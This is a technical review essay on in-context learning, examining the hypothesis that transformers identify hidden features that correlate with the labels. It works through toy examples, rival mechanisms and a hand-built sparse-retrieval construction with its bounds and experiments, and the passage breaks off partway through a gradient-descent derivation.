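# In-context learning as the identification of hidden features that correlate with labels: evidence and theory

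## The hypothesis and what would count as evidence for it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with its label. The prompt ends with the query, an unlabeled input, and the model has to predict its label. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) opens with a typical case. A complaint about cold soup has the label "bar", a happy evening with friends has the label "foo", and so on for a dozen lines. The query is a remark about a place the speaker would not go back to, and the model answers "bar", even though nothing in its training tied that word to bad meals.

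The term "in-context learning" comes from the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. According to The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, the GPT-3 researchers used it for the adaptation that takes place within a forward pass, a single run of the network over the text. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, formalizes it as a predictor $T_\theta$ with fixed weights $\theta$ that takes $n$ demonstrations $C_n$ and a query $x_\star$ and returns $\hat{y}_\star = T_\theta(C_n, x_\star)$. How the predictor does this is still disputed. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) described the conditions under which the ability arises as "largely mysterious".

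Pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, leaves it with internal representations of many properties of a sentence, such as its sentiment, topic and language. One explanation of in-context learning, the feature-identification account, is that the model may identify which of these properties correlates with the labels in the prompt and then detect the same property in the query.

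### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ as

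$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_k a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_{i,k}^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention head number $k$ and $m_i^{l}$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, converts the match scores into attention weights that sum to one, and adds to the vector a weighted average of information from those positions. Information from the demonstrations can reach the end of the prompt, where the prediction forms, only through attention heads. The vectors and head outputs are the model's activations. The activations change with every prompt while the model's parameters stay fixed, so any learning from the prompt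 has to happen in the activations.

### The account in three steps

A hidden feature is a property of the input that the activations represent and the prompt does not name. For simplicity, let each feature $h_j$ take the value +1 or −1 on any input $x$, and code the two labels as +1 and −1 as well. The account then has three steps:

1. The network computes many features $h_1(x), \dots, h_m(x)$ of every input, the query included.
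2. It scores each feature by its agreement with the labels across the demonstrations, $s_j = \sum_i y_i\,h_j(x_i)$. A feature that always matches the label scores $n$, one that always opposes it scores $-n$, and an irrelevant one lands near zero.
3. It takes the feature with the largest score in absolute value and applies it to the query, reversing it if the score is negative.

*A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues, 2023) works out an early and explicit version of the hypothesis. In this version, a transformer splits the prompt into examples, finds the input coordinates that correlate with the label, and reads those coordinates off the query. The features are entries of the input. The hypothesis about language models goes further, because the network has to compute the features itself.

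The third step also has a softer form, in which every feature contributes in proportion to its score and the prediction is the sign of $\sum_j s_j\,h_j(x_\star)$. The two forms usually give the same prediction, but they can differ when one feature fits perfectly and many mediocre ones together outweigh it.

If the first step fails, the later steps lack the input they need. Gao and Gao found that some features, such as the third letter of a word and rules about digits, never guide the answer, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Their models do not represent these features linearly (as a direction in the residual stream) at the point where the answer forms. When the researchers wrote the missing class information directly into the activations, accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 71%, so the later steps evidently worked but had lacked this information.

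### Six reviews

The six reviews below form an example prompt with three candidate features. Positive sentiment, a film as the topic and a final exclamation mark each count as +1; negative sentiment, a restaurant as the topic and a final full stop each count as −1. The label "foo" counts as +1 and "bar" as −1.

| Review | Sentiment | Topic | Final mark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The film moved me to tears of joy! | +1 | +1 | +1 | foo |
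| 2. The noodles were superb. | +1 | −1 | −1 | foo |
| 3. That film has a clever, funny script. | +1 | +1 | −1 | foo |
| 4. The film's plot made no sense! | −1 | +1 | +1 | bar |
| 5. Our soup arrived cold. | −1 | −1 | −1 | bar |
| 6. The waiter ignored us! | −1 | −1 | +1 | bar |
| Agreements out of 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | |
| Score | +6 | +2 | −2 | |

The query is "The dessert was wonderful." Sentiment has the highest tally and the query is positive, so the predicted label is "foo". Topic alone would have given "bar". The softer form also predicts "foo", since the vote is 6 × (+1) + 2 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6.

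A latent concept is the unstated variable that determines the task. In this example, it is the rule that positive reviews get "foo" and negative ones "bar". Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, use "concept" for whatever generates the labels, whether a rule, a function or a program, and they distinguish predicting correctly from recovering the concept. A model that relied on the final punctuation mark, with full stops meaning "foo", would also label the dessert review correctly, although its rule fits only four of the six demonstrations. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, treat the concept as a coordinate that the model infers from the demonstrations, whether or not any human word matches it.

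With only six demonstrations, many features can also fit the labels by chance. A feature unrelated to the labels, with both values equally likely, matches or opposes all six with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Among a thousand such features, about thirty would fit the labels as well as sentiment does. Researchers use the term distractor feature for one that agrees with the labels in the demonstrations without determining them. Each further demonstration halves the expected number of accidental distractors, but many remain when the prompt is short. If models do well from a handful of examples, something must therefore favour sentiment before any matches are counted.

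### Three claims of different strength

"Transformers learn in context by identifying features" can mean that a transformer could work this way, that trained networks do, or that large language models do so on ordinary tasks. A constructive proof specifies weights that carry out the computation, which establishes only the first of these claims. Zhao notes that expressivity theorems in general show that suitable weights exist but leave open whether training finds them.

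Evidence for the middle claim mostly comes from small transformers trained from scratch on prompts full of input-label pairs. Researchers can examine the internals of these networks and compare them with the theory. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the networks are trained on the same narrow family of tasks used to test them, whereas a language model acquires the ability from text that wasn't arranged to teach it. They also compared hand-built weights with those of the language model LLaMA. One well-known construction needs matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, far sparser than any they measured in LLaMA, and a scaling factor that changes with the number of demonstrations. They were criticizing the gradient-descent explanation, but the same questions apply to a hand-built feature scorer.

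Gao and Gao show that a small network can solve a task with a different mechanism from the one larger pretrained models use. In the pretrained models they studied, a signal enables the readout of labels when some label has occurred at least twice. They then trained a transformer of 3.4 million parameters on a synthetic version of the task. It solved the task without such a signal, and developed one only after they changed the training data so that reading out a never-repeated label no longer helped.

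For the strongest claim, high accuracy is weak evidence, since every rival explanation predicts high accuracy on ordinary prompts.

### The rivals

Under task recognition, the demonstrations only indicate which already familiar task to perform, and the model labels the query using what it learned in pretraining. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines task recognition as prediction that depends on the inputs and the labels, but not on how they are paired. The paper contrasts this with task learning, in which the model learns the mapping from the pairs themselves. Bayesian treatments model task recognition as inference about a latent concept.

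A second possibility is that the model finds demonstrations that resemble the query and copies their labels. The best-known component of this kind is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it by these two behaviours, called prefix matching and copying. Reviews seldom repeat word for word, so the matching has to be loose. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues for such "fuzzy" matching, based on experiments that disable the heads with the highest matching scores.

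The gradient-descent explanation treats the forward pass as an optimiser. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that the layers adjust an implicit inner model to reduce its error on the demonstrations, then apply that model to the query. The fitted model may spread its weight over many features.

### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Labels changed | Two features fit equally well | Activations replaced |
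|---|---|---|---|
| Feature identification | Answers follow the new labels: reversed if flipped, near chance if random, correct if arbitrary but consistent | The scores tie, and a prior preference among features decides | Importing the selected feature from another prompt changes which property decides the label |
| Task recognition | With familiar label words, random or flipped pairs do little harm; with arbitrary labels, accuracy falls to chance | The more familiar task wins | Importing a task representation changes the task, even from a prompt with random labels |
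| Copying from similar demonstrations | As for feature identification | The demonstrations most like the query overall decide | Altering what one demonstration stores alters that demonstration's vote |
| Gradient descent | As for feature identification, if the fit is strong enough to override the starting predictor | Both features get weight, more for the one with larger values | Importing the fitted predictor changes the answers; the fit improves from layer to layer |

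Changing the labels is the easiest test. Swapping "foo" and "bar" in all six reviews changes the score of sentiment from +6 to −6, which is still the largest in size, so the dessert review should now get "bar". If the labels are the words "positive" and "negative" and the model merely recognises the task, the same swap should not change its answer. Label experiments can distinguish task recognition from the other three explanations, but they are poor at distinguishing those three from each other.

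A model that performs near chance on flipped labels may still have picked up a good deal from the demonstrations. Gao and Gao wrote the same prompts once with the natural label words and once with those words flipped. For each version they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the two margins measures how strongly the model follows the demonstrations, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words. In three models of three to four billion parameters, the first was 2.7–2.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the second was 2.2–2.7 nats, so the two effects nearly cancel when the labels are flipped.

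If we keep only reviews 1, 3, 5 and 6, sentiment and topic both score 4 out of 4, but they give different answers for the dessert. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts of this kind from real datasets, with sixteen demonstrations each, and tested the model only on queries where the two features conflict. The share of answers that follow one feature measures the model's preference, and 50% means it has none. Because the features tie, the tally alone can't predict a preference. Explaining one requires the further assumption that some features carry more weight from the outset, which is plausible. But unless that weight is measured independently, for example by how strongly the activations represent each feature, the account can fit any result, so the test can't provide evidence for or against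 it.

Replacing activations is the most demanding test and potentially the most informative. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. For example, two prompts could end with the same dessert review as the query, with labels decided by sentiment in one and by topic in the other. If the model stores the outcome of the scoring somewhere, copying the activations that hold it from the topic prompt to the sentiment prompt should make the model label the review by topic. Task recognition predicts a similar switch when both tasks are familiar, so the test is better if the prompt supplying the activations uses an arbitrary pairing of feature and label that pretraining cannot have supplied.

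Controls matter just as much. Tang and colleagues warn that patching a set of directions can steer a model even when the original computation never used them, so they ask for evidence that random directions and directions from other tasks don't have the same effect. Gao and Gao used a different control, in one set of six-demonstration prompts. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping its label, moved the margin by 2.87 nats, or changed the odds about eighteenfold. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats. They then kept the original text and copied in, from the altered prompt, only the signals that attention heads match against at the label tokens in nine layers. This reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 nats.

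### Where the rivals overlap with the account

Copying and feature identification can be the same calculation in a different order. Suppose the model measures the resemblance between the query and each review by multiplying their feature values and adding up, and then sums the labels with these resemblances as weights. For the dessert review the six contributions are −1, 3, 1, 3, −1 and 1. The total is 6, exactly what the feature vote gave, and the algebra guarantees it:

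$$\sum_i y_i \sum_j h_j(x_i)\,h_j(x_\star) = \sum_j s_j\,h_j(x_\star)$$

A single step of gradient descent on a linear predictor, starting from zero, yields the same expression up to a constant. Experiments on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between descriptions that agree on every input, but they can test whether the model selects one feature and ignores the rest. If it does, making the query resemble the "bar" reviews in length, topic and punctuation should not change its prediction, whereas a model that copies labels based on overall resemblance should become more likely to answer "bar".

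The mechanism that Gao and Gao describe is a borderline case, because it copies labels but selects them by matching a hidden feature. In their models, each label token stores the class of the sentence before it, and heads at the end of the prompt copy the labels whose stored class matches that of the query. A literal induction head could not choose between the labels in the sentiment prompt that Yang and colleagues discuss, because it attends to every label that follows an earlier colon, whether "positive" or "negative". They found that induction heads overlap mostly with the heads that promote the set of possible labels, while a largely separate group favours the correct one. Recognition and learning may therefore happen at the same time in different heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise distinguishes induction heads from "function vector" heads,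 which carry a compact representation of the task, though it treats the two as correlated.

Task recognition is also hard to separate from the feature-identification account. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might learn a new mapping by tracing the pattern back to concepts from pretraining, which they would count as an advanced form of recognition. Feature identification fits that description because the model already has the features from pretraining and only their pairing with the labels is new. The two accounts therefore disagree only about whether that pairing matters.

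The effect of example order is a problem for several accounts of in-context learning. Shen and colleagues point out that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a batch ignores it. The tally in the second step also ignores order, because it is a sum. Gao and Gao found that reshuffling the demonstrations changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, although the average margin stayed the same. They trace the effect to heads that favour recent labels and others that counteract them, and neither the tally nor the gradient step includes such heads.

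## A transformer built to find the input feature that matches the labels

In the table of six reviews, the labels had their own column. A language model receives a single string of tokens, so it has to identify which tokens are labels before it can compare any feature with them. Abernethy and colleagues build this step into their transformer, whereas most theory of in-context learning starts from a prompt that is already divided up.

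### Splitting the prompt

A prompt needs one delimiter between an input and its label and another between examples, but nothing marks which characters are the delimiters. The paper illustrates the problem with quotations from Shakespeare, each followed by a slash, the name of the play and a semicolon. The quotations also contain colons, commas and dashes, so the string could be split in several other ways.

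The construction tries every pair $\sigma$ of candidate delimiters and scores the pieces that each pair produces. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a piece of text standing alone. If a pair cuts the prompt $z$ into $k$ examples and a query $x_\star$, its score is

$$p_\sigma(z) = p_0(x_\star)\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_0(x_i)\,p_0(y_i)$$

and the pair with the highest score wins. This is a maximum-likelihood choice. Cutting at slashes and semicolons gives whole quotations and the names of plays, which are plausible texts by themselves. Cutting at colons and dashes gives fragments such as "/ Macbeth; To die," and even an empty piece, which are far less likely.

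One attention head handles each pair of example delimiter and label delimiter, so ten candidate delimiters need about a hundred heads per layer. For every token, the first two layers find the most recent example delimiter and the most recent label delimiter. The third layer checks that no example contains two label delimiters, and a split that fails this check gets a tiny floor probability $\nu$. The fourth layer computes the log-probability of each token given the text since the last delimiter, and the fifth adds these up. A final step compares the totals across heads.

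The number of layers does not depend on the length of the prompt, but the fourth layer involves a lot of computation. Abernethy and colleagues assume that pretraining supplies a module that returns the required log-probabilities, and they count this module as one layer. The assumption is reasonable because language models compute next-token probabilities, but they use their full depth to do so and condition on all of the preceding text. The module would have to ignore everything before the last delimiter, and do this for a hundred different choices of delimiter at once.

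How many examples the method needs depends on a gap parameter $c$. For each example, take the logarithm of its probability under the correct pair divided by its probability under some wrong pair. The assumption is that this log-ratio averages at least $c > 0$ for every wrong pair, whatever came earlier in the prompt. If $V$ is the number of candidate delimiters, the correct pair then wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

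$$n \ge \frac{16\,(\log \tfrac{1}{\nu})^2\,\log\tfrac{V}{\delta}}{c^2}$$

The proof treats the correct pair's lead over a wrong pair as a running sum. Each example adds at least $c$ to the lead on average and changes it by at most $\log(1/\nu)$ in either direction. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a sum is likely to deviate from its expected path, so the probability that a given wrong pair is ahead after $n$ examples is at most $\exp(-nc^2/8(\log\frac{1}{\nu})^2)$. Summing this bound over all wrong pairs gives the result.

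Doubling $c$ therefore cuts the required number of examples to a quarter, while adding candidate delimiters raises it only slightly. The bound is loose, though. Since $c$ can't exceed $\log(1/\nu)$, the bound is always at least $16\log(V/\delta)$. For ten candidates and a 5% risk of failure, that is 85 examples, far more than people usually write. The theorem gives a reason for some delimiters to work better than others, but it doesn't explain why a handful of examples is enough.

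Real models are sensitive to delimiters. Abernethy and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 four trivia tasks, such as matching scientists to the year of their death, and ran each task ten times. They separated examples with a newline, a slash or the word "but", and put a colon, an arrow, "is" or "is not" before the label. Accuracy varied with the choice. Newer models show the same effect. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the delimiter between examples causes large swings on standard benchmarks for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, enough to put any of the models in first place. *Think in Sentences* (2026) finds that tag-like markers work better than ordinary words such as "and", presumably because a word could also be part of the content. In the theory, such a word would have a small $c$.

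None of this is specific to maximum-likelihood segmentation. A model might do better with newlines simply because it saw many lists with newlines in pretraining. A more specific prediction of the theory is that a poor delimiter should matter less as the prompt gets longer, because the log-ratios accumulate.

### One relevant coordinate

After the split, the model has $n$ examples, each with an input of $m$ numbers $x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,m}$ and a label $y_i$. In the simplest task, the label equals one of the numbers, $y_i = x_{i,f}$. The latent concept is the position $f$, which is the same throughout the prompt. Each number is a separate token, which is closer to how a language model reads text than the usual theoretical setup, where the whole input is one vector. Abernethy and colleagues see the task as an abstraction of extracting a particular item from a passage.

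To compare the label with the coordinates, the construction needs embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) that reveal whether two numbers are equal. Write $\bar z$ for the embedding of the number $z$. The embedding assumption has three parts, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and some $\tau \ge 1$:

- Every embedding has length one, so $\langle \bar z, \bar z\rangle = 1$.
- Numbers at least $\varepsilon$ apart have nearly perpendicular embeddings: $|\langle \bar z, \bar z'\rangle| < 1/(2\tau)$.
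- Numbers within $\varepsilon$ of each other have an inner product of zero or more.

One way to satisfy it is to divide the range of values into buckets of width $\varepsilon$ and give each bucket a direction perpendicular to all the others. The embedding then does not encode order or distance, so 3 is as different from 4 as it is from 400, and the transformer can only test whether two numbers match.

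The network has four layers with one head each:

1. Each label attends to the coordinates of its own example, with weights proportional to $\exp\langle \bar y_i, \bar x_{i,j}\rangle$. Coordinates equal to the label get the largest weights. Each coordinate also passes along its position number $j$, so the label ends up holding a list of $m$ votes, one per position.
2. Each label attends equally to itself and all earlier labels, which averages their lists of votes. The small network that follows attention keeps only the position with the highest average.
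3. Each coordinate of the next input attends to itself and to the preceding label. The winning coordinate puts a weight of 1/2 on the label and the others put $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27, so a threshold can pick out the winner.
4. The value of that coordinate moves to the last token of the input, where the model makes its prediction.

The correct position gets a full vote from every example. Each time another position fails to match an example, it falls behind the correct one by at least $1/(4(m+1))$, up to a small approximation error, and it can never catch up. A position that has matched every example so far is tied with the correct one. Because the network adds up votes instead of permanently eliminating positions, it can also tolerate an occasional wrong label.

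To control which tokens attend to which, the construction gives every coordinate of every example its own block in the vectors, so the vectors grow with the length of the prompt. With five coordinates, five examples and ten buckets, they already have 275 dimensions.

### Two examples and three coordinates

Suppose the label always copies coordinate 2, and all different numbers have exactly perpendicular embeddings. The votes come out as follows.

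| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Votes from example 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | |
| Example 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Votes from example 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 | |
| Query | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 (predicted) |

In example 1, coordinates 2 and 3 both match the label. Their inner products with the label are 1, and coordinate 1's is 0, so the weights on coordinates 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to 1, $e$ and $e$. In example 2, only coordinate 2 matches, which breaks the tie. The third layer then flags coordinate 2 of the query, and the fourth returns its value, 3.

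A transformer of this kind makes a prediction for each example using the ones before it. Its prediction for example 2 uses only example 1, so it has to handle the tie. The proof breaks ties arbitrarily, which would give either 5 or 2. In the paper's illustration of the same situation, the output is a mixture of the tied coordinates, which would be 3.5 if they were weighted equally. This difference matters for the experiments.

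### How many examples it takes

Wrong coordinates can fit by chance, as with the six reviews, except that here only a match counts and not a consistent mismatch. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, +1 or −1, each of the $m-1$ wrong coordinates survives $n$ examples with probability $1/2^n$, and the expected number still consistent with every label is

$$\frac{m-1}{2^n}$$

For $m=5$, the expected number of wrong coordinates that match all the labels is 2 after one example, 1 after two, and 0.5 after three. The probability that only the correct coordinate matches is $(1-2^{-n})^{m-1}$, which is 59% after three examples and 88% after five. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of features. With a thousand coordinates, eleven examples bring the expected number of wrong matches below one half. With continuous random inputs, two coordinates are almost never equal,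 so a single example is enough to identify the correct one.

Suppose $K$ wrong coordinates match the example labels as well as the correct one does. Choosing one of the $K+1$ tied coordinates at random gives an expected squared error of $2K/(K+1)$ on a new input. Predicting their average halves this to $K/(K+1)$. For five coordinates and three examples, the expected error is 0.44 for choosing at random and 0.22 for averaging. A network trained to minimise squared error should therefore learn to average.

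The general theorem covers labels that are sums of $s$ coordinates and makes no assumption about how the inputs vary. It requires a number of examples of order

$$\frac{s\,\log(m/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

and then guarantees an average error of at most $2\varepsilon$. The argument is a longer version of the coin-flip count. A hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs survives $n$ examples with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. About $m^s$ sets of coordinates could be the right one, so all the bad ones are probably gone once $n$ exceeds roughly $s\log m$ divided by $p$. For coin flips $p$ is 1/2 and the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of $m$. The factor $1/\varepsilon$ is there because some coordinates may be wrong only rarely.

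Those coordinates are distractor features. One that agrees with the correct coordinate on 95% of inputs has about an even chance of matching the labels on all fourteen examples. The transformer can choose it without violating the theorem, because it would then be wrong on only one query in twenty. But this reasoning holds only if the query comes from the same source as the demonstrations. Si and colleagues tested language models only on queries where two features conflict, and the bound gives no guarantee for such queries.

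As with the delimiters, the constants are too large to account for learning from a few examples. For one relevant coordinate out of five and a 5% risk of failure, the explicit version of the bound gives no guarantee until $n$ reaches 31, although the direct count gives a unique answer 88% of the time after five examples. The stated bound also leaves out a further factor of $s$, which matters when $s$ is greater than 1. The last step of the proof replaces $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/s$ because the errors of $s$ coordinates add up, and this multiplies the number of examples by $s$.

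### Several relevant coordinates

Now suppose the label is the sum of coordinates 1 and 2, and the prompt contains the inputs (2, 5, 5) and (3, 1, 1) with labels 7 and 4. Coordinates 2 and 3 are equal in both examples, so the sum of coordinates 1 and 3 fits the labels equally well. Every coordinate therefore belongs to a pair that fits, and if the transformer chose two coordinates independently, it could choose 2 and 3, whose sums of 10 and 2 match neither label.

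Abernethy and colleagues avoid this by finding the coordinates one at a time, a method they call iterative deflation. The transformer runs the one-coordinate search, subtracts the embedding of that coordinate's value from the embedding of the label, blocks the coordinate, and searches again. If it picks coordinate 2 first, subtracting the embedding of 5 leaves the embedding of 2 in the first example, so coordinate 3 no longer matches but coordinate 1 does. If it picks coordinate 1 first, coordinates 2 and 3 are still tied, but either would complete a consistent answer.

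The procedure needs embeddings that are closer to perpendicular as $s$ grows ($\tau \ge 2s$). Under this condition, a relevant coordinate that the procedure has not yet found has an inner product of at least 3/4 with the remainder. A coordinate whose value matches none of the relevant values has an inner product of at most 1/4, so the two are easy to separate.

The paper gives two different bounds on the transformer's depth. The overview and the start of the appendix give $O(m)$ layers, where $m$ is the total number of coordinates. The main text later gives $O(s)$ stacked blocks, one for each of the $s$ relevant coordinates. The detailed proof in the appendix supports $O(s)$, because each of the $s$ rounds takes a fixed number of layers, about four. Both bounds are correct, since $s$ cannot exceed $m$, but $O(s)$ is more informative. With three relevant coordinates out of a thousand, the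 network would need roughly a dozen layers, plus a few to make the prediction, rather than thousands.

A more serious problem is that the proof for several coordinates assumes the label's embedding equals the sum of the embeddings of the relevant coordinates. A label of 7 made from 2 and 5 would have to be embedded as the sum of the embeddings of 2 and 5. But 7 is also 3 plus 4, and the token "7" has only one embedding, which cannot in general equal both sums. The embedding assumption does not guarantee this property either. The proof therefore works only if the label's representation preserves which values were added. The one-coordinate construction is unaffected because its label equals the coordinate.

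### What the trained networks did

To compare the construction with a trained network, Abernethy and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with one head per layer and 128-dimensional vectors on the one-coordinate task with $m=5$. They trained one network on Gaussian inputs, another on inputs of random +1s and −1s, and a third on an even mixture of the two. They chose the relevant coordinate afresh for each training sequence and trained the networks to minimise the squared error of their predictions. For each test, they averaged over 64 new sequences of five examples that shared the same relevant coordinate.

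With Gaussian inputs, the loss of the mixed network fell to zero after a single example. This rules out ordinary least squares, which would need five examples to determine five unknown weights, and one step of gradient descent on a linear predictor, which would spread weight over all the coordinates. The network must have used the fact that only one coordinate matters. With ±1 inputs, several coordinates often remained consistent with the labels for the first three or four examples and the loss was higher, but it dropped as soon as the examples identified the correct coordinate.

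Any good predictor for this task would behave like that, whatever its mechanism, so the attention maps are more informative. In layer 8, the last layer, the token where the network makes its prediction attended mostly to the relevant coordinate of the current input, which matches the read-out step. With ±1 inputs, the attention was more spread out at first and sharpened as examples accumulated. In one sequence, three of the five coordinates matched the first label, and on the second example the network divided its attention evenly among those three. It evidently averaged over them rather than choosing one, as the squared-error calculation suggests it should.

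At layer 6 the same token attended to all the previous labels, which resembles the pooling of votes. The correspondence is loose, because in the construction the pooling happens at the labels, and the next input attends only to the latest one. The 2023 preprint presented the pattern as a match with the theory, but the published version adds that it appeared only in the one-coordinate tasks with $m=5$. When the researchers trained on sums of three coordinates out of ten, attention at the last layer still fell on the three relevant coordinates, though not quite evenly, and attention at layer 6 was "seemingly arbitrary". That network can't have been running the deflation procedure as written, because the procedure needs about a dozen layers for three coordinates and the network had eight. Its labels were also plain numbers.

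The network trained only on ±1 inputs did as well on Gaussian inputs as the mixed network. It could not have done this just by memorising how to handle two values, so it had probably learned something close to a general test for equality. The network trained only on Gaussian inputs did badly on ±1 inputs, yet its last-layer attention looked much like that of the other networks. Abernethy and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to commit to a feature after the first example, which is harmless with Gaussian inputs but usually premature with ±1 inputs.

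All of this evidence comes from attention weights, which show where a head could take information from. Nobody altered the activations to check that the predictions depended on that information. Support is fairly good for the read-out at the last layer, which recurred across tasks and networks, but much weaker for the voting step.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof constructs the weights but doesn't show whether training would find them. Abernethy and colleagues treat pretraining as a given probability distribution over texts and don't analyze how the weights are learned.

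A separate body of theory covers whether gradient-based training can recover hand-built in-context algorithms, and *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) surveys it briefly. In the results closest to this task, the model does not have to infer the relevant positions from labelled examples, which is the task's central step. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) analyses gradient descent on a problem where the model must pick out a few relevant tokens, but the query specifies which ones. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) studies a version where the relevant positions are the same for every input, so the weights can store them.

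Shen and colleagues raise another doubt about proofs that exhibit one particular set of weights. They followed the language model GPT-J over part of its training and found that its in-context accuracy on a news-classification task hardly changed while its parameters kept changing. If the ability survives such changes, many different weight settings must produce it. An explanation would have to cover all of them, and we can learn little about the rest from a single hand-built one.

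Other constructions also solve sparse tasks. *Transformers as Statisticians*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues, shows that transformers can implement a broad class of standard statistical methods. These include the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, which their transformer implements by gradient descent. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer can recover sparse weights with an optimisation procedure that is itself learned. Abernethy and colleagues argue that their own mechanism is more natural than Bai's because it uses softmax attention, whereas Bai's uses a modified form of attention that real models lack. That is a reason to look for the voting mechanism in trained models, but there are at least three possible mechanisms, and proving that a transformer can implement one of them doesn't show which one trained models use.

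It is unclear what a "coordinate" would be in a language model. The general definition of the task allows a map $\psi$ that turns the raw input into features, with the label a sum of a few entries of $\psi(x)$. The construction assumes $\psi$ is known from pretraining and sets it to the identity, so the features are the input tokens themselves. The proof therefore doesn't explain where features such as sentiment come from. Sentiment also has no token of its own, since it depends on the whole sentence and shares a vector with many other properties.

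A variant in the appendix comes a little closer. It receives the whole input as one token and finds the relevant coordinate by computing its index one binary digit at a time, which takes about $\log m$ layers. But each coordinate still has its own block of the vector, whereas features in a language model may lie along overlapping directions, in which case a match with one would partly register as a match with others.

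The construction also has no prior for choosing between features that fit equally well. Abernethy and colleagues suggest adding the pretrained model's own predictions about the label as a tie-breaker, which they call an easy modification but do not carry out.

This task differs from the six reviews most in its labels. The first layer checks whether the label equals a coordinate of the same example. This works when the label is a copy of a number, and perhaps when a happy review is labeled "positive", but the word "foo" does not equal anything in the review. Its connection to positive sentiment appears only across several examples, as "foo" keeps turning up with happy reviews and "bar" with unhappy ones. The construction also fails when the labels are simply reversed, because if the label is always the opposite of coordinate 2, that coordinate never matches and gets the fewest votes. One could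 add a flipped copy of every coordinate, and further coordinates for every pair of label words, but then the known features would already contain most of the answer. The tally used for the six reviews handles reversed labels without these additions.

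## Weighting features by their correlation with the label

Exact matching of coordinates fails when the label is a word like "foo", but the tally from the six reviews still works. One attention layer can compute the tally for all the features at once if its input vectors already contain the feature values.

### The tally as an attention layer

The calculation is easiest to follow with linear attention, a simplified form that theorists often study. It uses the raw match scores as weights, without the softmax function that makes them sum to one in standard attention. Let $x_i$ be the list of $d$ feature values of demonstration $i$, $y_i$ its label as a number, and $x_\star$ the features of the query. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general formula for the prediction of one such layer. If the match scores compare only features, and the layer passes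 on only labels, the formula reduces to

$$\hat y_\star = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_\star^\top U x_i)\,y_i = x_\star^\top U r, \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$$

The matrix $U$ comes from the layer's weights and is the same for every prompt, while $r$ depends on the demonstrations. Each entry $r_j$ is the average product of feature $j$ and the label, which equals their correlation if both have mean zero and variance one. For the six reviews, $r = (1, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, which is the row of scores divided by six. If $U$ is the identity matrix, the layer's prediction is the soft vote from the six reviews, also divided by six.

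The result also extends to softmax attention under some conditions. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that softmax attention behaves like linear attention on linear regression when the prompt is long, though a prompt of six reviews is short. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) reports that linear attention learns only the linear part of a relation, so it learns nothing from labels that have zero correlation with each individual feature.

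### One step of gradient descent

The same vector $r$ appears when we fit a linear predictor $w^\top x$ to the demonstrations by gradient descent. The squared error and its gradient are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)\,x_i$$

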